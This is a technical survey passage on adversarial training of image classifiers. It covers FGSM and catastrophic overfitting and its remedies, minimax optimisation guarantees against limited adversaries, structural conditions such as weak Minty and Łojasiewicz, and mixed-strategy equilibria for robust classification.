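In adversarial training with k = 1 and y₀ = 0, the inner problem is to maximise q · δ over the ball, where q is the gradient of the loss in the input at the clean image. By definition, the maximum is r times the dual norm of q. For the ℓ∞ ball the dual norm is ‖q‖₁, by the same argument as for a linear classifier, and the substitute objective is

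(1/n) · Σᵢ [ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + r‖qᵢ‖₁].

This is ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. For a Euclidean ball, the penalty is r‖q‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures at initialisation, ‖q‖₁ grows as the square root of the input dimension. For the same r, a penalty of r‖q‖₁ is then about seven times larger for a 224 × 224 image than for a 32 × 32 one.

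The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the maximising perturbation, r sign(q). FGSM training evaluates the real loss at this perturbation and takes a descent step on θ with δ held fixed. For a smooth loss, this step matches a gradient step on the penalised objective up to terms of order r². FGSM training does not differentiate the input gradient with respect to θ, so each update takes two gradient computations, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

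The theorem does not support this at the radii people use. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ ball with r = 8/255 has a Euclidean diameter of 2r√3072, or about 3.5. With all constants equal to 1, the condition for k = 1 requires ε to be at least 8.3, but the envelope's gradient never exceeds 1 when the loss is 1-Lipschitz in θ. To reach ε = 0.01, r would have to be about 830 times smaller, which is a hundredth of one brightness level out of 255. With the quadratic substitute, r would have to be about 90 times smaller than 8/255. Real networks have other constants, and a ReLU network has no finite ρ at k = 1.

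### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training still works for a while. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 at r = 8/255 and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. "Start" is the perturbation at which FGSM computes its gradient.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
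| FGSM, zero start, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the runs that ended at 0%, the networks had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training data, while they remained robust to FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it happens suddenly and affects robust accuracy on the training data as well as the test data.

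They attributed this to a lack of diversity. FGSM from a zero start changes every pixel by exactly r or −r, so the network might learn to resist only those values. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball before training on it. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD, so training does not need perturbations from the interior of the ball.

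They argue instead that the linear approximation breaks down. FGSM finds the exact maximum if the input gradient is the same throughout the ball, so they measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point of the ball around it. Until around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The cosine then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

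The linear substitute was accurate for more than twenty epochs on a set hundreds of times larger than the theorem would allow with unit constants. It then failed because training changed the network. The theorem assumes fixed L, B and ρ that hold for every θ, whereas FGSM training does nothing to keep the loss close to linear. It minimises the loss at one point of the ball. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the gap between the two can grow without the training loss rising. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tend to lie further inside the ball than those of a robust one. This is consistent with a loss that is low at the FGSM point and high between the clean input and that point.

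The failure also occurs in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at r = 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and removing it raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the length. At r = 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives about the same average length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with the 7/255 step reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping. A step of 16/255 removes the benefit because it ends at a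 corner of the ball from any starting point.

The random start only increases the radius at which training fails. On CIFAR10 it extended the working range from r = 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. Two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger radii. Early stopping prevents the drop to 0%, but at 16/255 FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached only 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

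Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the cosine to the training loss, which penalises the breakdown directly. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because GradAlign differentiates input gradients with respect to θ. FGSM avoids this differentiation by not using the penalised objective.

Some methods address the same defect with less computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images. To first order, an FGSM step raises the loss by r‖q‖₁, so the linear approximation has already failed at these images. A penalty on them eliminated the collapse with negligible extra computation.

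N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than r (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits this stronger, unclipped noise with preventing the collapse. Such noise should make perturbations longer, so shortening them is probably not the only reason a random start works. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) offers a better explanation, which is that training on noisy inputs itself makes the loss more linear. Three other common image augmentations did not have this effect.

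Poor linearity describes the collapse but doesn't explain why training leads to it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with a label. Because the perturbation depends on the correct label, a network could learn to infer the label from it, which would explain the jump in accuracy under FGSM.

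*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at r = 8/255 and saved the weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. PGD accuracy with the averaged weights stayed at 44–46%. Along the straight line from the averaged to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that minimizing the training loss does almost nothing to counter the drift.

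That flatness is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where accuracy under the training attack doubled at the collapse and the training loss should have fallen noticeably. The effect Pan measured also disappears unless the batch-normalisation statistics are recomputed first.

The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than a threshold. An attack with fewer steps can miss the collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed. Pan added the resets to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of this method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the method scored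 0.25 points above a multi-step reference with roughly half the computation.

Resets do not fix plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this to a persistent direction in its drift, which eventually shifts the average too. The theoretical argument for resetting assumes drift without such a direction, so it does not apply to the training runs in which Pan measured the collapse.

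## Limited adversaries and structural conditions on the loss

A penalty on the perturbation or a small perturbation set makes the inner maximisation tractable. Other guarantees keep the original loss and perturbation set. Some assume that the adversary runs a known algorithm of limited power, and the network is trained against the perturbations that algorithm finds. This training takes polynomial time but can leave φ high. Others assume that the gradients satisfy an inequality that stops the players from cycling, but the strongest of these inequalities fail even for networks with one hidden layer.

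### Training against a known attack

An attacker who can't solve an NP-hard problem will run something like 40 steps of gradient ascent instead. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, take that attack as given. Let A₁, …, A_k be the attacker's algorithms, and let Aᵢ(x, zᵢ) be the output of the i-th one when the defender plays x and the random seed zᵢ fixes its starting point. The attacker runs all k and keeps the best output. The defender minimises

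g(x) = E[max over i of f(x, Aᵢ(x, zᵢ))].

Since g depends on x alone, this is ordinary minimisation, and the hardness results for games do not apply. With a single deterministic attack A, the gradient is

∇g(x) = ∇ₓf(x, A(x)) + A′(x)ᵀ ∇ᵧf(x, A(x)),

where A′(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the attack's output. The PGD loop uses only the first term. The second describes how a change in x alters the perturbation that the attack finds. It vanishes if the attack has reached a point where ∇ᵧf is zero, so it matters most for short attacks. Differentiating through the attack's steps gives both terms and roughly doubles the cost of an update.

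The theorem assumes that |f| is at most B, that f is G-Lipschitz and L-smooth, and that each attack's output is a-Lipschitz in x with an a′-Lipschitz derivative. Then g is weakly convex with constant L̂ = L(1 + a)² + Ga′. Stochastic subgradient descent reduces the expected squared gradient norm of g's Moreau envelope to ε² within 16BL̂G²(1 + a)²/ε⁴ steps. If the attacks are deterministic, a proximal method needs order ε⁻³ gradients, or order ε⁻² times a polynomial in k, up to logarithms.

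The constants can be very large. For T steps of plain gradient ascent with step size η, Fiez and colleagues prove that a = (1 + ηL)^T and a′ = 4(H/L)(1 + ηL)^(2T) suffice, where H is the Lipschitz constant of the second derivatives. If ηL = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and the other constants are 1, the bound is about 8 × 10¹¹ descent steps for a 10-step attack and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for a 40-step attack. If f is concave in y, a grows only linearly with T.

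The theorem also does not cover methods that use projection, such as PGD. For example, let f(x, y) = xy with y in [0, 1]. One projected ascent step from y = 0 gives y = min(1, ηx), so g(x) = x·min(1, ηx), whose slope drops from 2 to 1 at x = 1/η. This downward kink means that g is not even weakly convex. PGD on an ℓ∞ ball also keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which makes its output jump as x changes.

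### What a stronger attack can still do

A low value of g guarantees a low loss only against the listed attacks. In the earlier game xy − y³/3, one ascent step of size 1 from y = 0 reaches y = x, so g(x) = x² − x³/3. Descent on g from x = 1 again ends at x = 0, where φ is four times its minimum. If the attacker also has an algorithm that always returns y = −2, g becomes the larger of x² − x³/3 and 8/3 − 2x. For x between 0 and 2, its minimum is at x = 1, which also minimises φ.

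Fiez and colleagues observed this dependence in a test from generative modelling, where a generator is trained to produce data that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real data. The generator has one parameter, x, and the discriminator has one, y. The objective is −ln(1 + e^(−xy)) − ln 2, and the correct answer is x = 0. The discriminator started from a random y between −0.5 and 1 and took T ascent steps of size 0.01. With T = 100, training missed x = 0 in both cases, but it came much closer when it differentiated through the attack than when it did not. With T = 1,000, it reached x = 0 either way.

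The pattern follows from the form of the objective near x = 0, which is about xy/2 minus a constant. The attack therefore moves y from its average start of 0.25 to about 0.25 + sx/2, where s = T/100. The gradient that treats y as fixed is zero on average at x = −0.5/s, and the full gradient, which differentiates through the attack, is zero on average at x = −0.25/s. These points are −0.5 and −0.25 for T = 100, and −0.05 and −0.025 for T = 1,000. Differentiating through the attack halves the error, and making the attack ten times longer divides it by ten.

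The adversarial training experiment used MNIST and a network with two convolutional and two hidden fully connected layers. Training ran for 100 passes over the data in batches of 50, with a step size of 0.0001 for the weights. The attack took 10 gradient ascent steps of size 4, without taking the sign of the gradient or using projection. Over five runs, training with the full gradient gave higher accuracy under attack than training with the usual partial gradient, and both did much better than ordinary training. The ranking was the same against attacks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and against an attack using Adam. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them.

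The result is encouraging but narrow. Without projection, only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. The accuracies therefore don't measure robustness within a ball of fixed radius and aren't comparable to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported on MNIST. The network also uses ReLU units and max pooling, which violate the theorem's smoothness assumptions.

Fiez and colleagues checked whether the exponential constants appear in practice. They took the networks saved after 25, 50, 75 and 100 training passes, attacked 100 batches with 20 to 100 ascent steps, and measured the length of ∇g. It grew far more slowly than exponentially in the number of steps, for step sizes of both 1 and 4. This is direct evidence from an adversarially trained network, but it covers only part of what the theorem needs. The length of ∇g can stay small while A′(x) is large, because the formula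 for ∇g multiplies A′(x) by ∇ᵧf, which shrinks as the attack converges. The constant a′, which dominates the bound for long attacks, concerns how fast A′ changes, which they did not measure.

### Greedy adversaries

*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) restricts the adversary without fixing its algorithm. The adversary may follow any ε-greedy path from the current y. Such a path moves y at unit speed, and at every point the loss f(x, ·) along it either rises at a rate above ε or has a slope of at least −ε and a second derivative above √(Hε), where H is again the Lipschitz constant of the second derivatives of f. The second case lets the adversary leave saddle points and local minima. The greedy maximum g_ε(x, y) is the highest loss that these paths can reach from y.

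A pair (x\*, y\*) is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- At x\*, the gradient in y has length at most ε at y\*, and no second derivative in y exceeds √(Hε). So y\* is approximately a local maximum.
- x\* is approximately a local minimum of g_ε(·, y\*), also in the sense of first and second derivatives.

The greedy maximum can jump as x changes, so the second condition has to be modified. In *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization*, Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2021) give the example min(x²y², 1), with paths along which the loss must rise at a rate of at least 1/2. At y = 1 the slope in y is 2x², so the adversary cannot raise the loss above about 1/4 when x is just below 1/2, but can raise it to 1 when x is just above 1/2. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore cap g_ε at its value at x\* and average the result over Gaussian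 noise of standard deviation σ in x. The cap keeps the averaging from shifting exact local minima.

Their theorem holds for any bounded f with Lipschitz second derivatives and unconstrained x and y. An equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm finds one from any starting point with probability at least 9/10. The number of evaluations is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/σ, H, the number of variables d and the bound on |f|. It depends on d because the algorithm uses first and second derivatives in y but only values of f in x.

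1. From the current pair, propose a change to x. The proposal comes from noisy descent steps whose gradient estimates use only the loss after the adversary's response.
2. At the new x, let the adversary climb greedily from the current y to an approximate local maximum y′.
3. Keep the new x and y′ if the loss there is lower than before by a fixed amount. Otherwise stop.

Cycling is impossible because the loss after the adversary's response falls in every accepted round, and it can't fall forever if f is bounded.

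The algorithm of Keswani and colleagues uses only first derivatives. The loss must rise at a rate of at least ε along their paths. At each step, the algorithm draws a random change to x, lets the adversary respond by gradient ascent, and usually rejects the change if the loss has not fallen enough. It stops after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The number of gradient evaluations is polynomial in 1/ε, the bound on |f| and L, and does not depend on d. They also extend the method to compact convex sets, which would include a perturbation ball.

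The independence from d relies on a weak definition of a solution, which requires only that a randomly proposed change to x lower the loss by a set amount τ with probability less than some ω. Suppose the loss is linear in x with a gradient of length 1, and the proposals have length 1 and a uniformly random direction. With a million parameters, a typical proposal changes the loss by about 0.001. A drop of τ = 0.01 is then a ten-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 10⁻²³, so the point counts as a solution although the loss has a steep downhill direction. Keswani and colleagues also allow proposals drawn from noisy gradients, which avoid this problem, and they use these to train generative networks.

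Neither version protects the defender in the game xy − y³/3. At x = 0 and y = 0, the first and second derivatives in y are both zero, so no greedy path leaves y = 0. Changing x can't lower the greedy maximum below 0, because the adversary can always stay at y = 0, where the loss is 0 for every x. The pair (0, 0) therefore satisfies both definitions, but the worst-case loss at x = 0 is 8/3, which occurs at y = −2. A greedy adversary at y = 1 can't reach y = −2 either, because it would have to cross lower losses on the way.

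### A game with a limit cycle

Structural conditions go the other way: they keep the original game and assume that its gradients behave. A game that Daskalakis and colleagues use as a test shows what these conditions have to exclude. Both players choose a number in [−1, 1], and the objective is

f(x, y) = (4x² − (y − 3x + x³/20)² − y⁴/10) · exp(−(x² + y²)/100).

Both gradients are zero at the origin, where the worst-case loss also has its minimum. In the reported simulations, GDA, extragradient and optimistic GDA (a relative of extragradient that reuses the previous gradient) all entered the same limit cycle from every starting point except the origin.

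Near the origin, f is about −5x² + 6xy − y². Let z = (x, y) and let F(z) be the gradient in x followed by the negative gradient in y, so that a GDA step is z − ηF(z). Here F(z) ≈ (−10x + 6y, −6x + 2y), which is linear with −4 as its only eigenvalue and (1, 1) as the eigenvector. GDA therefore multiplies small displacements along (1, 1) by 1 + 4η, and extragradient multiplies them by 1 + 4η + 16η², so both methods move away from the origin for every step size. The defender's steps cause this, because the loss curves downward in x when y is fixed at 0. The origin is a minimum in x only when the adversary responds to x.

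GDA with small steps converges near the origin if the adversary's ascent steps are more than five times as long as the descent steps, because the linear map's eigenvalues then have positive real parts. Two-timescale GDA relies on the same effect. The PGD loop is closer to this regime than to plain GDA. Keswani and colleagues' algorithm also converges on this objective.

### The weak Minty condition

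In a convex-concave game with a saddle point z\*, F(z) · (z − z\*) is never negative, so the direction −F(z) never points away from z\*. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan relaxed this in 2021. Their weak Minty condition asks for a solution z\* with

F(z) · (z − z\*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² for all z.

The players may move away from z\*, but only where the gradients are large compared with the angle. The method for this case is extragradient with the second step size halved. From z, it takes a trial step to z̄ = z − F(z)/L, then updates to z⁺ = z − F(z̄)/(2L).

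1. Expanding the square gives ‖z⁺ − z\*‖² = ‖z − z\*‖² − F(z̄) · (z − z\*)/L + ‖F(z̄)‖²/(4L²).
2. Since z − z̄ = F(z)/L, the condition at z̄ gives F(z̄) · (z − z\*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z̄)‖² + F(z̄) · F(z)/L. If F is L-Lipschitz, ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖, and so F(z̄) · F(z) ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖².
3. Together, ‖z⁺ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − (1 − 2ρL)‖F(z̄)‖²/(4L²).

If ρ < 1/(2L), the distance to z\* never increases, and some trial point has ‖F‖ ≤ ε within 4L²‖z₀ − z\*‖²/((1 − 2ρL)ε²) rounds, where z₀ is the starting point. Gradient descent on a smooth function has the same order ε⁻² rate.

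Shortening the second step of extragradient can make it converge where it would otherwise cycle. Fiez and colleagues prove that for every fixed step size, extragradient circles forever on some quadratic ax²/2 + bxy − ay²/2. With a step size of 0.5 and b = 1, this happens at a ≈ −0.136, where the function is neither convex in x nor concave in y. The weak Minty condition holds there with ρL ≈ 0.27, and the method with the shorter second step brings the players about 14% closer to the origin in every round. In the limit-cycle game, by contrast, the direction (1, 1) forces ρ to be at least 0.5. This exceeds the limit 1/(2L), which is below 0.04 because L is at least 13.2.

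The condition also fails for a simple network with output v · tanh(Wx) when the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is logistic.

1. Since tanh is an odd function, changing the sign of every weight leaves the output unchanged. If weights θ\* and perturbations δ\* satisfy the weak Minty condition, so do −θ\* and δ\*. The inequality is linear in z\*, so the average of the two solutions satisfies it too, and in that average every weight is zero.
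2. Near zero weights, the average loss is about ln 2 − ½v · Wc, where c is the average of yᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ\*). Take a unit vector u and a small t, and let v = tu and W = t·ucᵀ/‖c‖. Then F(z) · (z − z\*) is about −t²‖c‖ and ‖F(z)‖² about t²‖c‖²/2, so the condition requires ρ ≥ 4/‖c‖.
3. The Lipschitz constant L is at least ‖c‖/2. Hence ρ ≥ 2/L, which is four times the limit.

The argument fails only if c = 0, meaning that the adversary exactly cancels the difference between the two classes' average inputs. The condition may still hold in a region around a trained network, and a run that starts close enough would then stay there, but such a guarantee assumes that most of the training has already been done. The expansion in step 2 also supports Mangoubi and Vishnoi's definition. The loss curves downward at zero weights, so their second-order condition excludes this constant classifier for small enough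 ε and σ, while the first-order Nash condition allows it.

### Łojasiewicz conditions

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition met earlier concerned the adversary only. The two-sided version adds the same requirement for the defender:

½‖∇ₓf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)) for all x and y.

With this addition, gradient descent finds the global minimum of φ instead of a stationary point. Let y maximize f(x, ·). The adversary's PŁ condition gives ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y), and the added condition then gives ½‖∇φ(x)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − min f(·, y)). Since min f(·, y) is at most min φ, φ also satisfies a PŁ condition, and each descent step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. With κ = L/μ, gradient descent needs on the order of κ² log(1/ε) steps, each requiring an attack of about κ steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

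This condition is too strong to hold over a network's whole parameter space. When all weights are zero, the gradient in θ is zero for every perturbation, so the condition would make the constant classifier optimal on every perturbed data set. Any network that can achieve a lower loss than that classifier violates it. A PŁ inequality in θ can hold near the random initial weights of a very wide network, and separate convergence proofs rely on this.

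The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KŁ) condition is much weaker, especially in its local form. For each x it requires

(φ(x) − f(x, y))^α ≤ C‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖

only for those y whose loss is already close to the maximum, with an exponent α between ½ and 1. At the boundary of Y, the part of the gradient that pushes out of the set does not count. PŁ is the case α = ½ without the restriction to nearby losses. The local form tolerates lower local maxima elsewhere, such as those Mądry and colleagues found around images.

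The condition makes φ differentiable, with a weaker kind of smoothness. By the argument given earlier for PŁ, if y is a maximiser at x and the defender moves by h, the loss at y stays within (CL‖h‖)^(1/α) of φ(x + h). Since 1/α > 1, this error is negligible compared with ‖h‖ for short steps. Gradient descent on φ with exact attacks then needs order ε^(−1/(1−α)) steps, which is ε⁻² for α = ½ and ε⁻⁴ for α = ¾. The loss xy − y⁴/4 is an example with α = ¾, and its φ(x) = ¾|x|^(4/3) has infinite curvature at 0. Gradient ascent from a point inside the region closes the gap to the maximum geometrically for α = ½, and like 1/t² after t steps for α = ¾.

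Unlike the two-sided PŁ condition, this one holds for some realistic networks. Theorems that go back to Łojasiewicz guarantee it at each fixed θ if the activations are analytic, such as tanh, and the perturbation set is an ordinary norm ball. They don't bound C or the size of the region, and both can degenerate as θ changes. In the game xy with y in [−1, 1] and a small x > 0, the value at y = −1 is 2x below the maximum, but the gradient in y is only x. No fixed C satisfies the condition there as x shrinks to 0, so the region must shrink instead. The same happens wherever φ has a kink, and minimising φ steers training towards kinks. The attack must also start inside the region, and finding such a start may be as hard as finding the worst perturbation. The sampling method of Luo and colleagues (2026) needs no condition of this type, but it is limited to perturbations with few dimensions.

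### Following a path to an equilibrium

*STay-ON-the-Ridge* drops the structural conditions and assumes only smoothness and a mild condition that ensures the method's path is well defined. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the method converges to a first-order Nash point. The variables of both players together range over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. A variable is satisfied if the controlling player's partial derivative with respect to it is zero, or if it is at an end of [0, 1] and that player's direction of improvement points out of the interval.

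The method starts at the corner where all variables are zero and satisfies them one at a time. While working on variable i, it keeps the earlier variables satisfied and the later ones fixed. If the earlier ones all have zero gradients, this imposes n − 1 linear constraints on the direction of motion in n dimensions, which leaves one line. A fixed rule chooses which way to follow it.

In the game (x − ½)(y − ½), the method starts at (0, 0), where the minimiser can lower the value by increasing x. The path runs along the edge to (1, 0), where x is satisfied, and then y increases. At (1, ½) the gradient in x reaches zero, and increasing y further would leave x unsatisfied. The path turns and follows the line y = ½, on which x stays satisfied, until the gradient in y is also zero at (½, ½). On the game with the limit cycle, the method went almost straight from the corner (−1, −1) to the origin.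 The older Follow-the-Ridge method also solved that game, but in a second test it ended at a corner that was not an equilibrium unless it started close to the solution.

No quantity falls steadily along the path. A parity argument like the one behind End-of-the-Line proves that the path ends, but it gives no polynomial bound on the path's length. Because the problem is PPAD-hard, such a bound is unlikely for any method.

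Each move also requires second derivatives of f and the solution of a linear system with up to n unknowns. For adversarial training on CIFAR10, n would include 3,072 pixel values for each of 50,000 training images, or about 154 million variables, plus the network's weights. The path ends at a first-order Nash point, and the constant classifier already satisfies the conditions for one.

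## Mixed strategies for the classifier and the adversary

The game between a single network and a single list of perturbations may have no saddle point. If each player can instead choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its options, a saddle point exists under assumptions that neural networks can meet. Computing one still requires near-optimal attacks or near-optimal training, and no known method guarantees either.

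### How randomising restores a saddle point

Let the minimiser draw x from a distribution P and the maximiser draw y independently from a distribution Q. The objective becomes the expected loss

F(P, Q) = E[f(x, y)].

If P is an equal mixture of two distributions, the expected loss is the average of their expected losses. F is therefore linear in P, and by the same argument in Q, whatever the shape of f. A linear function is both convex and concave. With a suitable measure of closeness, the distributions on a compact set also form a compact convex set, so the minimax theorem applies to F whenever f is continuous. However, the minimiser must now choose a distribution over all possible parameter vectors instead of a single vector.

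The game xy − y³/3, with y in [−2, 2], has no saddle point when each player makes a single choice, and its lowest worst-case loss is 2/3, at x = 1. Suppose the adversary plays y = 1 with probability 2/3 and y = −2 with probability 1/3. The average of y is then 0 and the average of −y³/3 is 2/3, so the expected loss is 2/3 for every x, and the minimiser can't gain by changing x. When x = 1, the loss is at most 2/3 and reaches that value at both y = 1 and y = −2, so the adversary can't gain either, and x = 1 and this mixed strategy form a saddle point.

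The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 because these weights cancel the gradients in x, which are 1 at y = 1 and −2 at y = −2. DDi, the method that combines several worst perturbations in one training step, would compute the same weights at x = 1. The minimiser doesn't need to randomise here because f is convex in x, so replacing a distribution over x by its mean never raises the loss. A network's loss is not convex in θ, so the defender may have to randomise too.

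### What the defender gains

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half of the data has label −1 and lies at 0. The other half has label 1 and is split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The adversary can move each input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that predicts 1 only to the left of −1/2 and one that predicts 1 only to the right of 1/2.

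The adversary can cause an error on every input against either classifier alone. If the defender picks one of the two at random, the adversary has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0, and the error rate falls to 75%. If the adversary also guesses at random, neither player can do better by changing strategy.

The gain depends on the defender having only these two classifiers. One that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 50% under attack, and no classifier can do better, because the adversary can move all the data to 0. With two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a randomised one:

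1. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts 1 at x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that predicts 1 exactly where p(x) > t.
2. On an input with label −1, the adversary's best chance of success is the largest value of p within reach. This equals the share of thresholds t for which the adversary can fool h_t on that input. The same holds for label 1, with the smallest value of p.
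3. The error rate of the randomised classifier under attack is therefore the average of the error rates of the h_t, and at least one h_t is no worse than the average.

In the example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with an error rate of 100%, and thresholds above 1/2 give the constant classifier, which has an error rate of 50%. The average of the two rates is 75%. So with two classes, randomising can only help when the choice of classifiers is restricted.

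With three classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one. Suppose there is one input of each class, the inputs are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the adversary can move each input by at most 1. The adversary can then move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, where a deterministic classifier must misclassify at least one. At most one of the three inputs is therefore safe from the adversary, and the error rate is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two nearest classes with equal probability at each midpoint, and predicts the class of the nearest corner everywhere else, has an error rate of only 1/2. The adversary can guarantee an error rate of at least 1/2 by moving each input to one of its two adjacent midpoints with equal probability, so this strategy and the randomized classifier form a saddle point.

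The corners are exactly 2r apart. Meunier and colleagues point out that if two classes are more than 2r apart, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors under attack. The same is true for three classes, so randomising gains nothing when they are that far apart.

### An existence theorem

Meunier and colleagues prove that the adversarial game has the same value in either order of play if both players can randomise. They assume the following:

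- The loss lies between 0 and a fixed bound M for all parameters and inputs.
- Wherever the loss jumps as the input changes, it takes the higher value at the jump (upper semicontinuity).
- Closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are for images under any norm.

The adversary then has an optimal mixed strategy, and the defender can get arbitrarily close to the value of the game. The defender can attain this value if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ.

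The theorem does not assume convexity or smoothness. For a two-class network with continuous activations, it even applies when the loss is the number of errors, as long as an output exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. It applies to cross-entropy only if the loss is bounded, for example by limits on the weights and inputs.

In the proof, the adversary moves each data point to a random position in its ball. The data distributions it can produce this way form a compact convex set, and the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution. A minimax theorem by Fan, which requires compactness for only one player, completes the argument. According to Meunier and colleagues, Pinot and others showed in 2020 that randomised classifiers are more robust than deterministic ones, but only against adversaries that are penalised for perturbing the data and do not randomise.

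If the attacker knows the distribution P over networks, a random attack is no stronger than the best single perturbation of each input. The equilibrium P therefore minimises the expected loss against an attacker who knows P but not which network the defender will draw.

### Mixing a fixed list of networks

Suppose the defender already has L trained networks and only has to choose the probability of using each. The worst-case expected loss is a convex function of these L probabilities, because it is a maximum of linear functions. Meunier and colleagues minimise it by projected subgradient descent:

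1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Find the perturbations that maximise the expected loss of the current mixture.
3. Compute the average loss of each network on the perturbed data.
4. Lower each network's probability in proportion to its loss, project back onto the set of probability distributions, and return to step 2.

If the attack in step 2 gives every network's average loss to within c, the best mixture found in T rounds is within 2c + 2M√(L/T) of the optimum. With four networks (L = 4), M = 1 and exact attacks, this bound reaches 0.05 after 6,400 rounds, and each round requires an attack on the whole training set.

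Exact attacks are the difficulty. A closed formula gives the worst perturbation for one linear classifier, but Meunier and colleagues argue that attacking a mixture of linear classifiers is already NP-hard. Finding the perturbation that fools the most classifiers amounts to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a data set, with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. (In their version the zero perturbation is a trivial solution, because they count an output of exactly zero as an error. The argument works if only outputs with the wrong sign count.)

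Their second algorithm avoids the exact attack by replacing the maximum over the ball with a smooth substitute. It draws random perturbations u₁, …, u_k of each input and uses

τ · ln( (1/k) · Σⱼ exp(ℓ(uⱼ)/τ) ),

where ℓ(u) is the mixture's expected loss at u and τ > 0 controls how closely the expression follows the maximum. This is convex and smooth in the probabilities, so an accelerated gradient method closes the gap to its minimum at a rate of 1/T². But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor exp(M/τ), which for M = 1 is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The bound for small τ also requires that a random perturbation have a reasonable chance of being nearly the worst one, and in thousands of dimensions that chance can be astronomically small.

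For images, Meunier and colleagues replaced the random perturbations with the results of five short PGD runs and set τ = 0.001, for which exp(1/τ) has more than 400 digits. They also trained the networks' weights, alternating between updating a randomly chosen network and updating the probabilities. The attacks always targeted the whole mixture. The guarantees don't apply to this procedure, which Meunier and colleagues call a heuristic.

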